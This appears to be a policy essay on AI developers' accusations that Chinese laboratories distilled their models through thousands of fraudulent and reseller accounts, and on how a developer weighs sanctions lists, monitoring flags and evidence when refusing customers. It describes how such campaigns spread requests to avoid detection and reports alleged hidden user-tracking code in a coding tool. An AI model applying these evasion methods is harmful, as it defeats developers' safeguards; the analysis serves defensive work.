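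Anthropic says it identified each company with "high confidence", using technical records and, in some cases, what other companies had seen on their own systems. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched the Moonshot records to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running, and later compared the timing with MiniMax's public product plans. Within a day of Anthropic releasing a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it. Ordinary customers also switch to new models, so the move is weaker evidence of purpose than the requests themselves. DeepSeek, for example, asked Claude for inoffensive ways to answer questions about dissidents and party leaders, and Anthropic thinks it wanted the answers to train its own models to avoid those subjects.

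Many of the accounts belonged to resellers. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Closing such a network also cuts off those customers. Anthropic does not explain how it separated their requests from the laboratories' when it counted the exchanges.

The accusation against Alibaba was larger. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) describes a letter that Anthropic sent to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee on 10 June. In it, Anthropic attributed more than 28.8 million exchanges, made through almost 25,000 accounts from 22 April to 5 June, to operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen. Spread evenly over those 45 days, this comes to about 26 exchanges per account per day. One busy programmer could match that rate, so Anthropic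 had to connect the accounts before it could recognise a campaign.

OpenAI has disclosed much less about its own Alibaba case. According to The Next Web, it suspended Alibaba-linked users in June and reported the suspected distillation to the American government. The public learned of this only in July. OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups* says that OpenAI disclosed the suspension after the Financial Times contacted it about its sales to Singapore subsidiaries of Chinese groups, including Alibaba's. If the suspended users worked for that subsidiary, OpenAI caught a customer it had knowingly accepted, but if they came through other accounts, the case is weak evidence about the risk of serving the subsidiary openly.

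### Whether the government confirmed the accusations or repeated them

| Date | American developers | American government |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | Microsoft's security team notices accounts possibly linked to DeepSeek; Microsoft and OpenAI block them | |
| February 2026 | OpenAI warns lawmakers about DeepSeek; Anthropic accuses three companies | |
| 23 April | | White House accuses China of industrial-scale distillation |
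| 8 June | | Pentagon lists Alibaba as a Chinese military company |
| 10 June | Anthropic accuses Alibaba | |
| June | OpenAI suspends Alibaba-linked users | |
| 22 July | | White House official accuses Moonshot |
| 8 September | | Three agencies name six companies |

Developers made most of the early discoveries of distillation campaigns because the requests arrive on their servers. The Decoder dates the first blocked accounts to well over a year before the White House memo. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, wrote in that memo that the government had information about the campaigns. But Reuters' *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models* (2026) reports that the allegation appeared to rest on the suspicions of American AI firms.

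Anthropic then cited the government in turn. Eastland reports in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing AI models* that the company told the senators Alibaba had carried out its campaign after the White House memo, in defiance of the administration's warnings. By Anthropic's own dates, the campaign began the day before the memo, although most of it came afterwards. Anthropic also mentioned the Pentagon's listing of Alibaba, then two days old. That listing was based on Alibaba's alleged affiliations with state bodies and did not confirm the distillation. Counting the memo, the listing and the letter as three separate findings against Alibaba would overstate the evidence.

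The July accusation went beyond what Anthropic could have learned from its records. Quartz (2026) reports that Kratsios accused Moonshot of using a covert platform to distil Anthropic's Fable model for its own Kimi K3, and of acquiring restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand. A developer cannot see who bought servers in Thailand, so the government evidently had another source for at least that claim. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, Fable had been on general sale for only about 18 days, because Anthropic had switched it off for most of June. A laboratory can redirect its requests quickly, as MiniMax did, so Moonshot could have used Fable late in training, but Fable can hardly account for most of the model.

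On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued the fullest official statement, a joint advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens, the small units of text that models process, from American models since at least late 2024.

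Some of the advisory's claims clearly did not come from Anthropic's public accusations. The agencies added StepFun and Z.AI, included Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok among the targets, and dated Alibaba's distillation to late 2025, months before the campaign in Anthropic's letter. They credited no American developer in their accounts of DeepSeek and Moonshot. But Anthropic says it shares technical information with the authorities, and other developers may do the same privately. So the advisory may combine intelligence with company records, and outsiders cannot tell how much came from each.

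The agencies also made mistakes. They wrote that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, after that period and months after R1's release in January. DeepSeek later updated both of its models, so the agencies may have meant a newer version, but in that case they gave the wrong period. They also listed GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot allegedly distilled, though OpenAI lets anyone download it, so Moonshot did not need a fraudulent account to use it. These errors do not disprove the campaigns, but they are a reason not to treat every line of an official document as verified.

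The agencies judged that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying that Beijing ordered them to. The advisory recommends that developers improve detection, exchange intelligence and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, but it does not restrict anyone's access to a model. Altering answers could harm a wrongly suspected customer, who would get worse answers without knowing why.

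An accusation by a developer could soon have legal consequences. Current export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*). In June, a Republican and a Democratic senator planned an amendment to blacklist or sanction Chinese firms found to have improperly used American models' outputs to train competitors. Under such a law, the government might list a company largely on a developer's evidence, and the developer's screening software would then report that listing back to the developer as a match.

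### Replies, interests and gaps in the records

The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to Fox News when it reported the February accusations, Alibaba had no comment on Anthropic's letter, and none of the six companies immediately answered questions about the September advisory, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*. Their silence is weak evidence of guilt, because a company facing sanctions has good legal reasons to say nothing.

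The Chinese government replied on their behalf. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (27 July 2026), a spokesperson for the Chinese Ministry of Commerce said the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and have no legal backing. The ministry pointed to the very short interval between the releases of leading American and Chinese models, and said many American companies distil Chinese models too.

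The complaint about evidence has some merit. Anthropic has published totals and a general description of its methods, but outsiders cannot examine the accounts or check the attributions. Publishing more would help distillers avoid detection and might expose other customers' data. An independent auditor could inspect the records under a confidentiality agreement, which would avoid most of these risks.

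The ministry is also right that distillation is a common technique. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Kratsios defended what he called "legitimate AI distillation". The dispute is about fraudulent accounts and broken terms of service. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that American developers face lawsuits from authors and artists who say the companies trained on their work illegally. Those lawsuits may make the developers look hypocritical, but they have no bearing on whether the 25,000 accounts existed or who ran them.

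Anthropic's commercial interest is a better reason to doubt its accusations. When it accused Alibaba, it was preparing to go public, had a private valuation of $965 billion, and faced a threat to its business from cheap Chinese imitations. It also used the February accusations to argue for export controls on chips, a policy it already supported. Saying that rivals copied its work makes Anthropic look good and gives them less credit for their progress. Yet Anthropic could not say precisely how much the laboratories had gained. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence work, told Fox News that the gains were "meaningful" and "substantial".

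OpenAI has a different conflict of interest. It earns money from some Chinese-owned customers, so it has a reason to find fewer violations among them or to deal with violations quietly. It did suspend the Alibaba-linked users and report them, which counts in its favour. Because the two companies have opposite incentives, a case on which both agree is more convincing than either company's word alone. Their agreement about Alibaba would be stronger evidence if they had clearly reached it separately, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google share information about distillation, so one company's suspicion may prompt another's search.

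Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published an error rate for these attributions. To calculate one, a developer would need cases in which it later learned for certain who was behind the accounts, and such cases are probably rare. A developer could at least report how often its investigators disagree, or how often a second team reaches the same conclusion without seeing the first team's answer.

Developers also see only part of the traffic. When a customer buys a model through a cloud company, that company usually holds the account and payment records, and it may not share the prompts with the developer. Some large customers negotiate terms that bar the developer from storing their prompts and answers, so a lack of recorded misuse is weak evidence that there was none. Anthropic says that the reseller networks spread their requests over its own API and other companies' clouds, so no single company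 could see a whole campaign.

Sharing records helps with this, but it also raises objections. In its June letter, Anthropic asked the government to clarify how much information American competitors may share under antitrust law. An essay from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the cooperation among American developers as part of a new round of technology controls against China. A customer whom one developer wrongly suspects could also lose access to the other developers' services, without knowing what information the developers had shared.

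### Passports and hidden code

In June 2026 Anthropic shut down Fable and Mythos worldwide because it could not tell foreigners from Americans. The U.S. Senate (2026) raised this problem again in an August letter. Anthropic has begun asking some Claude users to photograph a passport or another official identity document, and sometimes to take a live selfie.

A passport check can show that a document appears genuine and that the person in front of the camera resembles its photograph. It also shows one citizenship, but not a second citizenship or a right of residence. A Chinese engineer with an American green card would therefore look foreign, even though export law does not treat lawful permanent residents as foreign persons. The check also does not show who employs the user, who pays for the account, or who types the requests a week later. Both founders of the logistics company could pass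 it without the developer learning anything about the holding company in Shenzhen.

Anthropic's published restrictions on Chinese access do not depend on a user's nationality. They allow a Chinese citizen to use the model while working for a British hospital in London, but they bar everyone, including British citizens, from using it for a Chinese-owned bank there.

The check is more useful against fake accounts. An operator can invent 25,000 names cheaply, but finding 25,000 people with documents and matching faces is expensive. At a hypothetical $40 each, the accounts would cost $1 million before anyone sent a request. A laboratory with enough money might still pay, and one that needed only a few accounts would spend very little.

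The privacy objection is that honest users have to hand over something they cannot easily replace. They can't change their face after a leak the way they could change a password. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed identity photographs of about 70,000 users. A record that connects a conversation to a passport could endanger a dissident who asks a model about censorship, even if the developer never misuses it. Asking for documents only after serious suspicion, or only for the most dangerous models, would expose fewer people than asking everyone.

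Users can see a request for a passport and refuse it, but in June 2026 Anthropic was criticized for a less visible check. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude Code Accused of Covertly Identifying China-Linked Users* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, describes allegations that the company's programming tool contained concealed code to identify users in China or behind Chinese proxies. Caixin's *Alibaba Bans Staff From Using Anthropic AI Tools Over Security Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged embedding hidden code to track certain users. Secrecy makes such a check harder to evade, but it also means that programmers who are wrongly identified don't know there is anything to dispute.

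Alibaba responded by ordering employees to stop using Anthropic's tools from 10 July, citing the risk of a back door. Anthropic had barred Chinese-owned companies from using Claude ten months earlier, so the order suggests that some Alibaba employees were using it anyway, though it does not show that they were using it for distillation.

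## What to do when a list and the evidence disagree

When Anthropic accused Alibaba in June 2026, the Pentagon had listed the company two days earlier, so a developer checking both sources would have found two reasons for suspicion. Often the sources conflict. Suppose an American developer has these three customers:

- The logistics company in Singapore is on no list. Six months after approving it, the developer's monitoring software flags requests for code that compares the names on freight and passenger bookings with a watchlist and sends an alert about each match. The company may be helping a police force track people.
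- The International Criminal Court in The Hague translates witness statements with the model, and nothing in its account suggests misuse. The United States, which had previously sanctioned some of its judges and prosecutors, put the court itself under sanctions on 9 October 2026.
- A police laboratory, in a country that the developer serves, was on the Entity List for helping to build a DNA database of an ethnic minority. Washington has just removed it in exchange for help against drug smuggling, much as it removed the Chinese forensic institute in 2023. The laboratory still runs the database.

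The sanctions on the court are real, but its account with the developer is invented, as are the other two cases. The court could plausibly be such a customer. *Artificial Sanctions* (Thorne, 2025) discusses how American sanctions might affect the court's use of AI and digital evidence.

### A blocked customer that nobody suspects of misuse

The developer has the least freedom with the court. American sanctions regulations use nearly the same wording in every programme that blocks property. In the version that CustomsMobile reprints, Americans may not provide "legal, accounting, financial" or other services to a blocked person unless the government authorises it. The ban applies even if the service would do no harm. The counter-terrorism version, on the government's eCFR site, applies "notwithstanding any contracts entered into" before it took effect, so a developer could not let a blocked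 customer finish a subscription it had already paid for.

The exception is a licence, which can be general, covering everyone who meets its terms, or specific, covering a named applicant or transaction. When OFAC listed the court's president and one of its trial lawyers in August 2026, OFAC's *General License No. 12* (2026) gave Americans about 30 days to wind down their dealings with the two. Any payment to them had to go into a blocked account. OFAC can also issue specific licences without an application, as it did for some dealings with Francesca Albanese, a United Nations rapporteur it listed in July 2025.

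Quell (2026) reports in *‘Piece by piece’* that American businesses have six months to end their ties with the International Criminal Court itself. Technology companies may have longer. Sputnik's *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of an article in the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant, describes a Treasury licence with no end date that lets American firms keep supplying, developing and maintaining enterprise software for the court. Sputnik is a weak source, but James Patrick Sexton, a sanctions researcher interviewed in the Asser Institute's *US sanctions against the ICC* (2026), also mentions several licences and warns that the United States can withdraw them at any time.

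The developer therefore has to decide whether a hosted language model counts as enterprise software. A translation tool the court bought for its whole staff might well qualify, but the developer's lawyers need to read the licence itself and, if still unsure, ask OFAC. If no licence covers the service, the developer has to close the account even if it is certain the court is harmless.

### Private evidence that creates a legal duty

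The police laboratory's case is less clear. The Entity List restricts sending goods, software and technology to listed parties, and a customer who queries a hosted model probably receives none of these. In October 2024, BIS told banks that its restrictions do not by themselves stop a listed party from receiving financial services, but recommended that banks weigh a listing heavily. An AI developer is probably in a similar position. It could perhaps have served the laboratory before the laboratory was removed from the list, and may still refuse it now.

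Export law can also restrict service to a customer who is on no list. eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* requires a licence for "any contract, service, or employment" that a U.S. person knows may assist certain activities or users. These include chemical and biological weapons work anywhere in the world, missile work in some countries, and military-intelligence bodies in China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela and a few other states. Because the rule covers services, a developer is not exempt even if a hosted model does not count as an export. BIS sometimes notifies a company that a particular activity needs a licence, but the requirement applies even without notice. For a military-intelligence customer, BIS's default is to refuse the licence.

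The logistics company's flagged requests might create a legal duty, depending on who wants the watchlist. The developer has to stop or apply for a licence if it learns that the client is an intelligence unit of the Chinese army. This rule probably does not apply if the client is an ordinary police force, even though the people on the watchlist may be in just as much danger.

As elsewhere in the export rules, knowing something includes being aware of a high probability that it is true. Officials may infer that awareness from a company's "conscious disregard" or "willful avoidance" of facts, according to the definition quoted on a compliance blog at NYU. No regulation defines "high probability" as a percentage.

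BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* explains how an exporter should handle warning signs, which it calls red flags. An exporter that sees none may generally rely on what the customer tells it, but if it sees one, it has to inquire and then reconsider everything it knows. If the customer can explain the flag, the sale may go ahead. Otherwise the exporter should drop the sale or send the facts to BIS, usually as a licence application, and wait for an answer.

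Some of these flags are meant to identify new companies standing in for listed ones. For example, a new customer may share senior managers or lead engineers with a listed company, or it may ask for something the seller originally designed for a company that is now listed. Another flag, about helping foreign companies train advanced models, appears obsolete because it refers to the cancelled control on model weights.

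The guidance warns companies not to "self-blind", for instance by telling sales staff not to let customers discuss what they want a product for. BIS usually treats such a policy as making a violation worse. It may also attribute one employee's knowledge to the whole company, so an analyst's note about the watchlist could matter legally even if no manager read it. But an exporter with no red flags has no general duty to look for them. A developer that monitors its customers carefully can therefore acquire duties that a less careful competitor avoids, which gives developers a reason to monitor less.

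A separate rule could affect a developer that helps customers run software on their own machines. BIS forbids anyone to service an item they know has been, or is about to be, exported illegally. If a customer admits that its servers contain smuggled chips, the developer's engineers should not help set up those servers.

### Limits on refusing an unlisted customer

American businesses may mostly choose their customers, and AI developers' terms normally let them suspend an account. The main limit is discrimination law. A federal statute from 1866 forbids racial discrimination in making contracts, which the Supreme Court has held includes discrimination by ancestry. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, also forbids businesses to discriminate by national origin or citizenship. A developer that suspended the logistics company over the watchlist code would face little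 legal risk under these laws. But it could be liable if it closed a San Jose programmer's account because she had a Chinese passport, unless a federal rule required it to.

European law can penalise a company for obeying American sanctions. The European Union's Blocking Statute forbids European companies to comply with the American laws listed in its annex, mainly on Cuba and Iran. It binds an American developer's Irish subsidiary but not the parent company. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled in a case about Telekom Deutschland, which had ended its contracts with the Iranian bank Melli. The court held that a company may end a contract without giving reasons, but must prove it had another motive if the evidence suggests it did so to comply with the American sanctions.

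In October 2026 Sexton said the EU's most controversial option was to extend the statute to the sanctions on the criminal court. If the EU did so, an American developer might break American law by supplying the model, and its Irish subsidiary might face a European fine for refusing to supply it. Sexton doubts that the statute would change much, because most companies would rather pay the fine than lose access to the American financial system.

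China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, also from 2021, forbids anyone to carry out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese people or organisations, and lets the victims sue. The law is a bigger risk for a cloud company with data centers and staff in China than for a developer with neither. If the logistics company's Shenzhen parent sued, the developer could answer that it had acted on the customer's conduct, not on a foreign government's sanctions. The developer would be in a better position if it had recorded its reasons when it made the decision.

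### How likely each customer is to be harmful

Where the law leaves a choice, the developer has to estimate how likely the customer is to do harm. In a hypothetical example, 100 of a developer's 100,000 customers are harmful. A list names 20 of the harmful customers and 180 harmless ones. Monitoring software flags 60 percent of harmful customers and 0.5 percent of harmless ones. Suppose for now that the list and the monitoring are independent, meaning that these rates are the same whether or not a customer is listed.

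That leaves 80 harmful and 99,720 harmless customers who are not on the list. Monitoring flags 60 percent of the 80, which is 48, and 0.5 percent of the 99,720, which is about 499. Of these 547 flagged customers, 48 are harmful, or about 9 percent. The same calculation for the other groups gives these results:

| Customer | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlisted, flagged | 48 | 499 | 9% |
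| Listed, flagged | 12 | 0.9 | 93% |
| Listed, not flagged | 8 | 179 | 4% |
| Unlisted, not flagged | 32 | 99,221 | 0.03% |

On these numbers, the logistics company is probably harmless even though the software flagged it, because harmless customers far outnumber harmful ones. A listing alone is about as informative as a flag alone, since 10 percent of listed customers (20 of 200) are harmful. The two together are much stronger evidence of harm, because very few harmless customers are both listed and flagged.

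The criminal court would be in the third group, with a 4 percent chance of being harmful. The actual chance is presumably far lower, because the developer knows much more about the court than just that it is listed and unflagged.

A second finding can change the result for the logistics company. Suppose the developer searches public tenders for a contract between the company and a police force, and such a search finds one for half of harmful customers and 1 percent of harmless ones. It would find a contract for 24 of the 48 harmful customers in the first row and about 5 of the 499 harmless ones. If it finds one for the logistics company, the probability that the company is harmful is therefore 24 in 29, or about 83 percent.

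The police laboratory was on the list until last week, and there is evidence against it. If the government removed it for reasons unrelated to its conduct, the developer learns nothing from the removal, and the estimated probability that the laboratory is harmful stays at 93 percent, the figure for a listed and flagged customer. Even if officials remove harmless parties three times as often as harmful ones, the ratio of harmful to harmless only changes from 12:0.9 to 12:2.7, which lowers the estimate to 82 percent. Officials would have to favor harmless parties much more strongly than that for a removal to outweigh the evidence of a database that is still running.

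These results depend on how many customers are harmful, which no developer has published. With the same list and monitoring but 1,000 harmful customers instead of 100, about 54 percent of the flagged, unlisted customers would be harmful. A developer could learn more by closely investigating a random sample of its flagged customers. Until then, reviewers can still use the calculation to avoid assuming that a detector that wrongly flags only one in 200 harmless customers is right about 199 of every 200 customers it flags.

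### Why the list and the monitoring may not be independent

A listed company knows that developers are looking for it, so it may send its sensitive requests through a reseller and use its own account only for harmless work. Suppose monitoring catches only 20 percent of harmful listed customers instead of 60. It then misses 16 of the 20, and the share of harmful customers among those listed but not flagged rises from about 4 percent to 8. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence that a company is harmless when the company has a reason to hide. This hardly applies to the court, which has an established public function and no obvious use for a hidden account.

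Reviewers who know that a customer is listed may also call an ambiguous request suspicious when they would have ignored it from anyone else. Suppose this raises the false alarm rate for listed customers from 0.5 percent to 5 percent. Monitoring would then flag 9 harmless listed customers along with the 12 harmful ones, so 57 percent of flagged listed customers would be harmful instead of 93 percent. A developer can prevent this by hiding the screening result from the first person who reads the requests.

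Shared tips are probably the biggest problem. A developer may tell an agency about a suspicious customer, and the agency may then list the customer or warn other developers. Their findings look independent, although they all come from the same flag. In the logistics company's case, suppose the second source is another developer instead of a search of tenders. One time in five, this developer repeats the first developer's suspicion. The other four times, it investigates for itself, as accurately as the tender search did. Overall, it would confirm the suspicion about 29 of the 48 harmful customers and about 104 of the 499 harmless ones. Only 22 percent of confirmed customers would be harmful, instead of 83 percent, even though the second developer investigated most cases itself.

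Companies already take their concerns to the government. Mayer Brown reports that the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter about Anthropic's models came after an American company approached senior officials. Such cooperation may well find more customers who are harmful, but it also makes agreement between a developer and the government weaker evidence than it looks.

### First the binding rules, then the reasons for the listing

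The developer should first work out what the law requires it to do. That depends on whether anyone involved is blocked, whether a licence applies, whether the developer knows of a weapons or military-intelligence use, and whether an agency has sent it an order. In the court's case, the answers to these questions may be enough to decide the matter. In the logistics company's case, to answer them the developer most urgently needs to find out who the client is.

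Starting with the law gives a developer's most cautious lawyers a lot of power. Governments punish violations but not excessive caution, so lawyers can easily say the law forbids serving the court when they would simply prefer not to. Sexton expects companies around the world to cut ties with the court despite the licences because they consider the financial and reputational risk too high. A developer can limit this problem by requiring its lawyers to name the provision that forbids the service. If they can't, the decision should go to someone who also has to answer for wrongful refusals.

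Next, the developer should find out why the government listed the party. In OFAC's *International Criminal Court-related Designations; Venezuela-related Designation* (2026), the SDN List entry for the court's president, Tomoko Akane, gives only personal details and a code for the executive order on the court. Willkie's *United States sanctions two ICC officials and issues new general license* (2026) reports that the Secretary of State, in his announcement, cited the two officials' part in efforts to investigate, arrest, detain or prosecute officials of governments that had not accepted the court's jurisdiction. None of this suggests that either official would misuse a language model. In September 2025, OFAC had also announced its listing of Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights group, as a court-related designation.

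The developer needs to know why the United States listed the laboratory and why it later removed it. The United States listed it over the DNA database and removed it for reasons related to drug smuggling. The removal did not address the database, so the developer should treat the original concern as still open. The developer could treat it as resolved if the laboratory had deleted the database and let an outsider confirm the deletion.

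The government may hold secret evidence that is much stronger than its published reasons, so a developer that dismisses a listing because of a vague one-sentence justification could be making a serious mistake. But the developer can't give extra weight to evidence that may not exist. In the invented example, the 10 percent figure for listed customers is an average that already includes both those with a damning secret file and those with hardly any file. A developer that knows nothing about the file should stay near that average and do its own investigation of the customer.

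### Evidence from somewhere else

The developer should check where each finding came from. If an agency's warning rests on the developer's own earlier report, the two count as one finding. A separate finding might come from a company register, a public tender, a court case or a researcher who has never seen the account. For the logistics company, a police bureau's tender to buy "passenger alert software" would be strong evidence, while a second alert from the same monitoring software would add little.

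Cloud companies can sometimes provide more evidence about a customer. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that providers of computing power could verify what customers are doing and limit access for those who break the rules, as banks and airlines already do. The proposal covers large customers who rent machines to train or run advanced models, not services that offer a finished model. Heim, Fist and colleagues think providers could tell what kind of work a customer is doing, and how much computing power it uses, mostly from information they already collect. If a supposed translation business were training a large model, its cloud provider might notice. But the provider could not check, for example, what data the customer was training on without access to the customer's code or data.

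An investigator who keeps searching will eventually find something suspicious about almost anyone. Suppose each check wrongly implicates 1 percent of harmless customers. After ten independent checks, about 10 percent will have been wrongly implicated at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰). So the developer should decide in advance which checks to run, and should count the ones that found nothing. Each search also exposes more of a customer's business to strangers. For a suspected spammer, that loss of privacy may be reason enough to stop after one or two checks.

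### Matching the response to the confidence and the harm

A developer has many options besides accepting or refusing a customer. It can lower the customer's usage limit, withhold its strongest model, or ask for documents and have a person review the customer's requests. It can also suspend the account, or terminate it and report the customer to the authorities, which is much harder to undo than a suspension.

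Termination makes sense when the chance that the customer is harmful, multiplied by the harm that termination would prevent, exceeds the chance that it is harmless, multiplied by the harm of wrongly cutting it off. If the customer has a 9 percent chance of being harmful, there are about ten harmless customers for each harmful one, so termination has to prevent more than about ten times the harm that a mistake would cause. If the chance is 83 percent, termination only has to prevent more than about a fifth of that harm. The developer should count only harm that termination would actually prevent, which may be very little if the customer can get the same help from a free model an hour later.

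| Confidence that the customer is harmful | Limited harm, such as spam | Grave harm, such as tracking dissidents or attacking a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Around 5 percent | Serve normally | Closer checks |
| Around 10 percent | Closer checks | Block the suspicious use and ask for an explanation |
| Around 50 percent | Lower limits | Suspend while investigating |
| Above 80 percent | Suspend, then terminate if nothing changes | Terminate, and report where the law requires it or someone is in danger |

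With the estimate at 9 percent, the developer would stop generating the logistics company's watchlist code and ask for an explanation, but keep translating its documents. If it then found the police tender, which raises the estimate to about 83 percent, it would terminate the account. If the client turned out to be Chinese military intelligence, the export rules would require the developer to stop unless it got a licence.

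The laboratory already knows that it was on the list, so the developer has little to lose by explaining why it is still cautious. The developer could refuse any work connected with the database and offer limited access to a separate team that identifies disaster victims, if it could check that the team was really separate. Otherwise the developer should refuse the laboratory, as it might have done a week earlier.

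A licence would let the developer serve the court normally. If it has none, the developer should close the account without suggesting that the court did anything wrong. It should also help the court retrieve its files while a wind-down licence still allows this.

Partial measures have a serious drawback, because they warn the people they are meant to restrain. Somebody building a tracking system can see that the developer has blocked one request, open an account through a reseller and break the next job into harmless-looking pieces. For the gravest harms, the developer may have to suspend accounts first and investigate afterwards, and accept that most of the customers it suspends on a single flag will be harmless. A suspension of two or three days does most businesses little harm, but it could be disastrous for a hospital that uses the model to schedule operations. The developer should therefore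 find out what depends on an account before suspending it.

Developers should take particular care with reports to the authorities, because an agency may list a customer based on one. A report should state what the developer observed, how confident it is, and which parts came from someone else. For example, it might say that the customer requested code to match bookings with a list of names, which would be useful to an investigator who later learns something new. It is dangerous to report that the customer works for Chinese intelligence if an analyst only guessed it.

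### The customer's answer and a date for review

The logistics company may have an innocent explanation. Freight companies have to check their customers against sanctions lists, using programs that compare names on bookings with a watchlist and send an alert when they find a match. So the company may have been building the same kind of screening tool the developer used on it. It could show that its watchlist is a copy of the SDN List and that the alerts go to its compliance office. A watchlist of people with Uyghur names, with alerts going to a police bureau, would be much harder to explain.

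A fair appeal requires the developer to tell the customer what kind of conduct caused the problem and which documents might help. Someone who did not make the original decision should review the customer's reply by a fixed deadline. Two weeks would be reasonable for a suspension, though a business that can't operate without the model needs an answer sooner. If the developer has shared its suspicion with others and then changes its mind, it should tell all of them. Otherwise, another company may still refuse a customer that has won its appeal.

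Appeals favour customers who are good at paperwork. A front company with an experienced lawyer may send perfect documents within an hour, while an honest start-up may take a week and leave some out. A harmful customer can also learn from an explanation what to hide next time. The developer can describe the conduct without revealing how it detected that conduct, and ask for evidence that is hard to fake, such as a call with the client who ordered the software. These measures will not stop a well-funded intelligence service, but most harmful customers are probably less prepared.

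A listed party cannot get its account back by appealing to the developer, because only the government can lift the ban or license an exception. The developer can tell the party where to petition and whether an existing licence might cover the service. If the developer has confused a customer with someone on the list, it can correct the false match itself.

Each decision should also have a review date. The court's case needs a review whenever the Treasury changes a licence, and at the latest before the six-month period ends in April 2027. A customer half owned by listed companies needs a review before 10 January 2027, when the suspension of the Affiliates Rule is due to end. The laboratory could have its review after six months, or sooner if it shows that it has deleted the database.

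Reviews tend to become a formality, because renewing a restriction takes one click and lifting it means taking responsibility for whatever happens next. When the suspected harm is limited, the developer can let a restriction expire unless a reviewer writes down a current reason to keep it. This would be reckless for a customer who had asked how to make nerve gas. For the logistics company, a restriction based on an unproven suspicion about a watchlist would lapse after a few months instead of staying on its account for years.

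## Whether a company should defer to the state's lists

A developer that keeps refusing the police laboratory after Washington has taken it off the Entity List goes against its own government's decision. Officials may have spent months negotiating the drug agreement that led to the removal, and nobody elected the developer to judge whether it was a good bargain. On one view, the developer should refuse the customers the law tells it to refuse and leave decisions about any others to the state.

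### The argument for deference

Governments have informants, intercepted messages and reports from allied services that companies lack, and officials answer to voters and courts. A public list also gives every firm the same rule, so whether a customer gets access does not depend on which company it approaches. If all this is right, a company that departs from the lists is making its own foreign policy without a mandate. Deference, taken literally, also requires the company to serve everyone the government has chosen not to bar, including the laboratory.

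Governments do have some intelligence that developers lack. No developer could have learned from its own records that Moonshot had acquired servers in Thailand, as the White House alleged. But developers made most of the early discoveries of distillation, and American lists covered only about 8 percent of the Chinese military AI suppliers that CSET found in public contracts. A developer also usually can't tell why a company is missing from a list. If officials investigated the company and found nothing, its absence is evidence in its favour. If they left it off to protect trade talks, they made a political choice that a developer might respect, but that choice isn't evidence about the company's conduct. And if they have never heard of the company, they haven't made a decision that a developer could defer to.

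Voters and courts hold the government only weakly accountable for its lists. Americans do not vote on individual listings, and a Canadian judge or a family in Xinjiang has no vote in American elections. Courts correct some mistakes, as WuXi's case showed, but nobody can realistically sue over a name left off a list for political reasons. Judges are also reluctant to question officials about security. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that when Anthropic challenged a Pentagon decision in 2026, two of the three judges asked at the hearing whether they could legally second-guess the Defense Secretary. Still, a developer answers to even fewer people than a government does. An applicant in Cairo whom it refuses has no vote in the company and generally no legal case against it.

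The weakest argument for deferring to the lists is that everyone gets the same rule. Alibaba is on the 1260H list, yet OpenAI and Google serve its Singapore subsidiary while Anthropic refuses to. Neither choice violates the list, which does not bind private sellers. Some government orders apply to only one company. The June 2026 letter about Fable and Mythos bound only Anthropic, and the Harvard Law Review essay notes that it was secret and came without warning.

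The charge that companies are conducting private foreign policy is fair in some cases. When Anthropic announced its ban on Chinese-owned customers, it wrote that AI companies "can and should take decisive action" so that the technology serves "US and allied strategic interests". That is a foreign policy, even if many American officials share it, and it went further than American law did. Any seller may turn customers away, but how much a refusal matters depends on what else the customer can buy. A refusal is an inconvenience if three other companies sell an equally good model, but if only one company has a model that can find flaws in a power grid's software, its refusal has much the same effect as a sanction, without the procedure that a sanction involves. The objection is therefore strongest for the most capable models, which would also do the most damage if sold to the wrong customer.

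### What the UN principles ask of companies

The main argument for independent judgement comes from the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the Harvard political scientist John Ruggie drafted and the UN Human Rights Council unanimously endorsed in June 2011. Under Principle 11, as Privacy International's *United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* summarises it, companies should avoid infringing people's human rights and should address harms in which they are involved. According to the official commentary, this responsibility exists "independently of States' abilities and/or willingness" to meet their own obligations, and "over and above compliance with national laws". The principles are not binding law, and no court enforces them directly.

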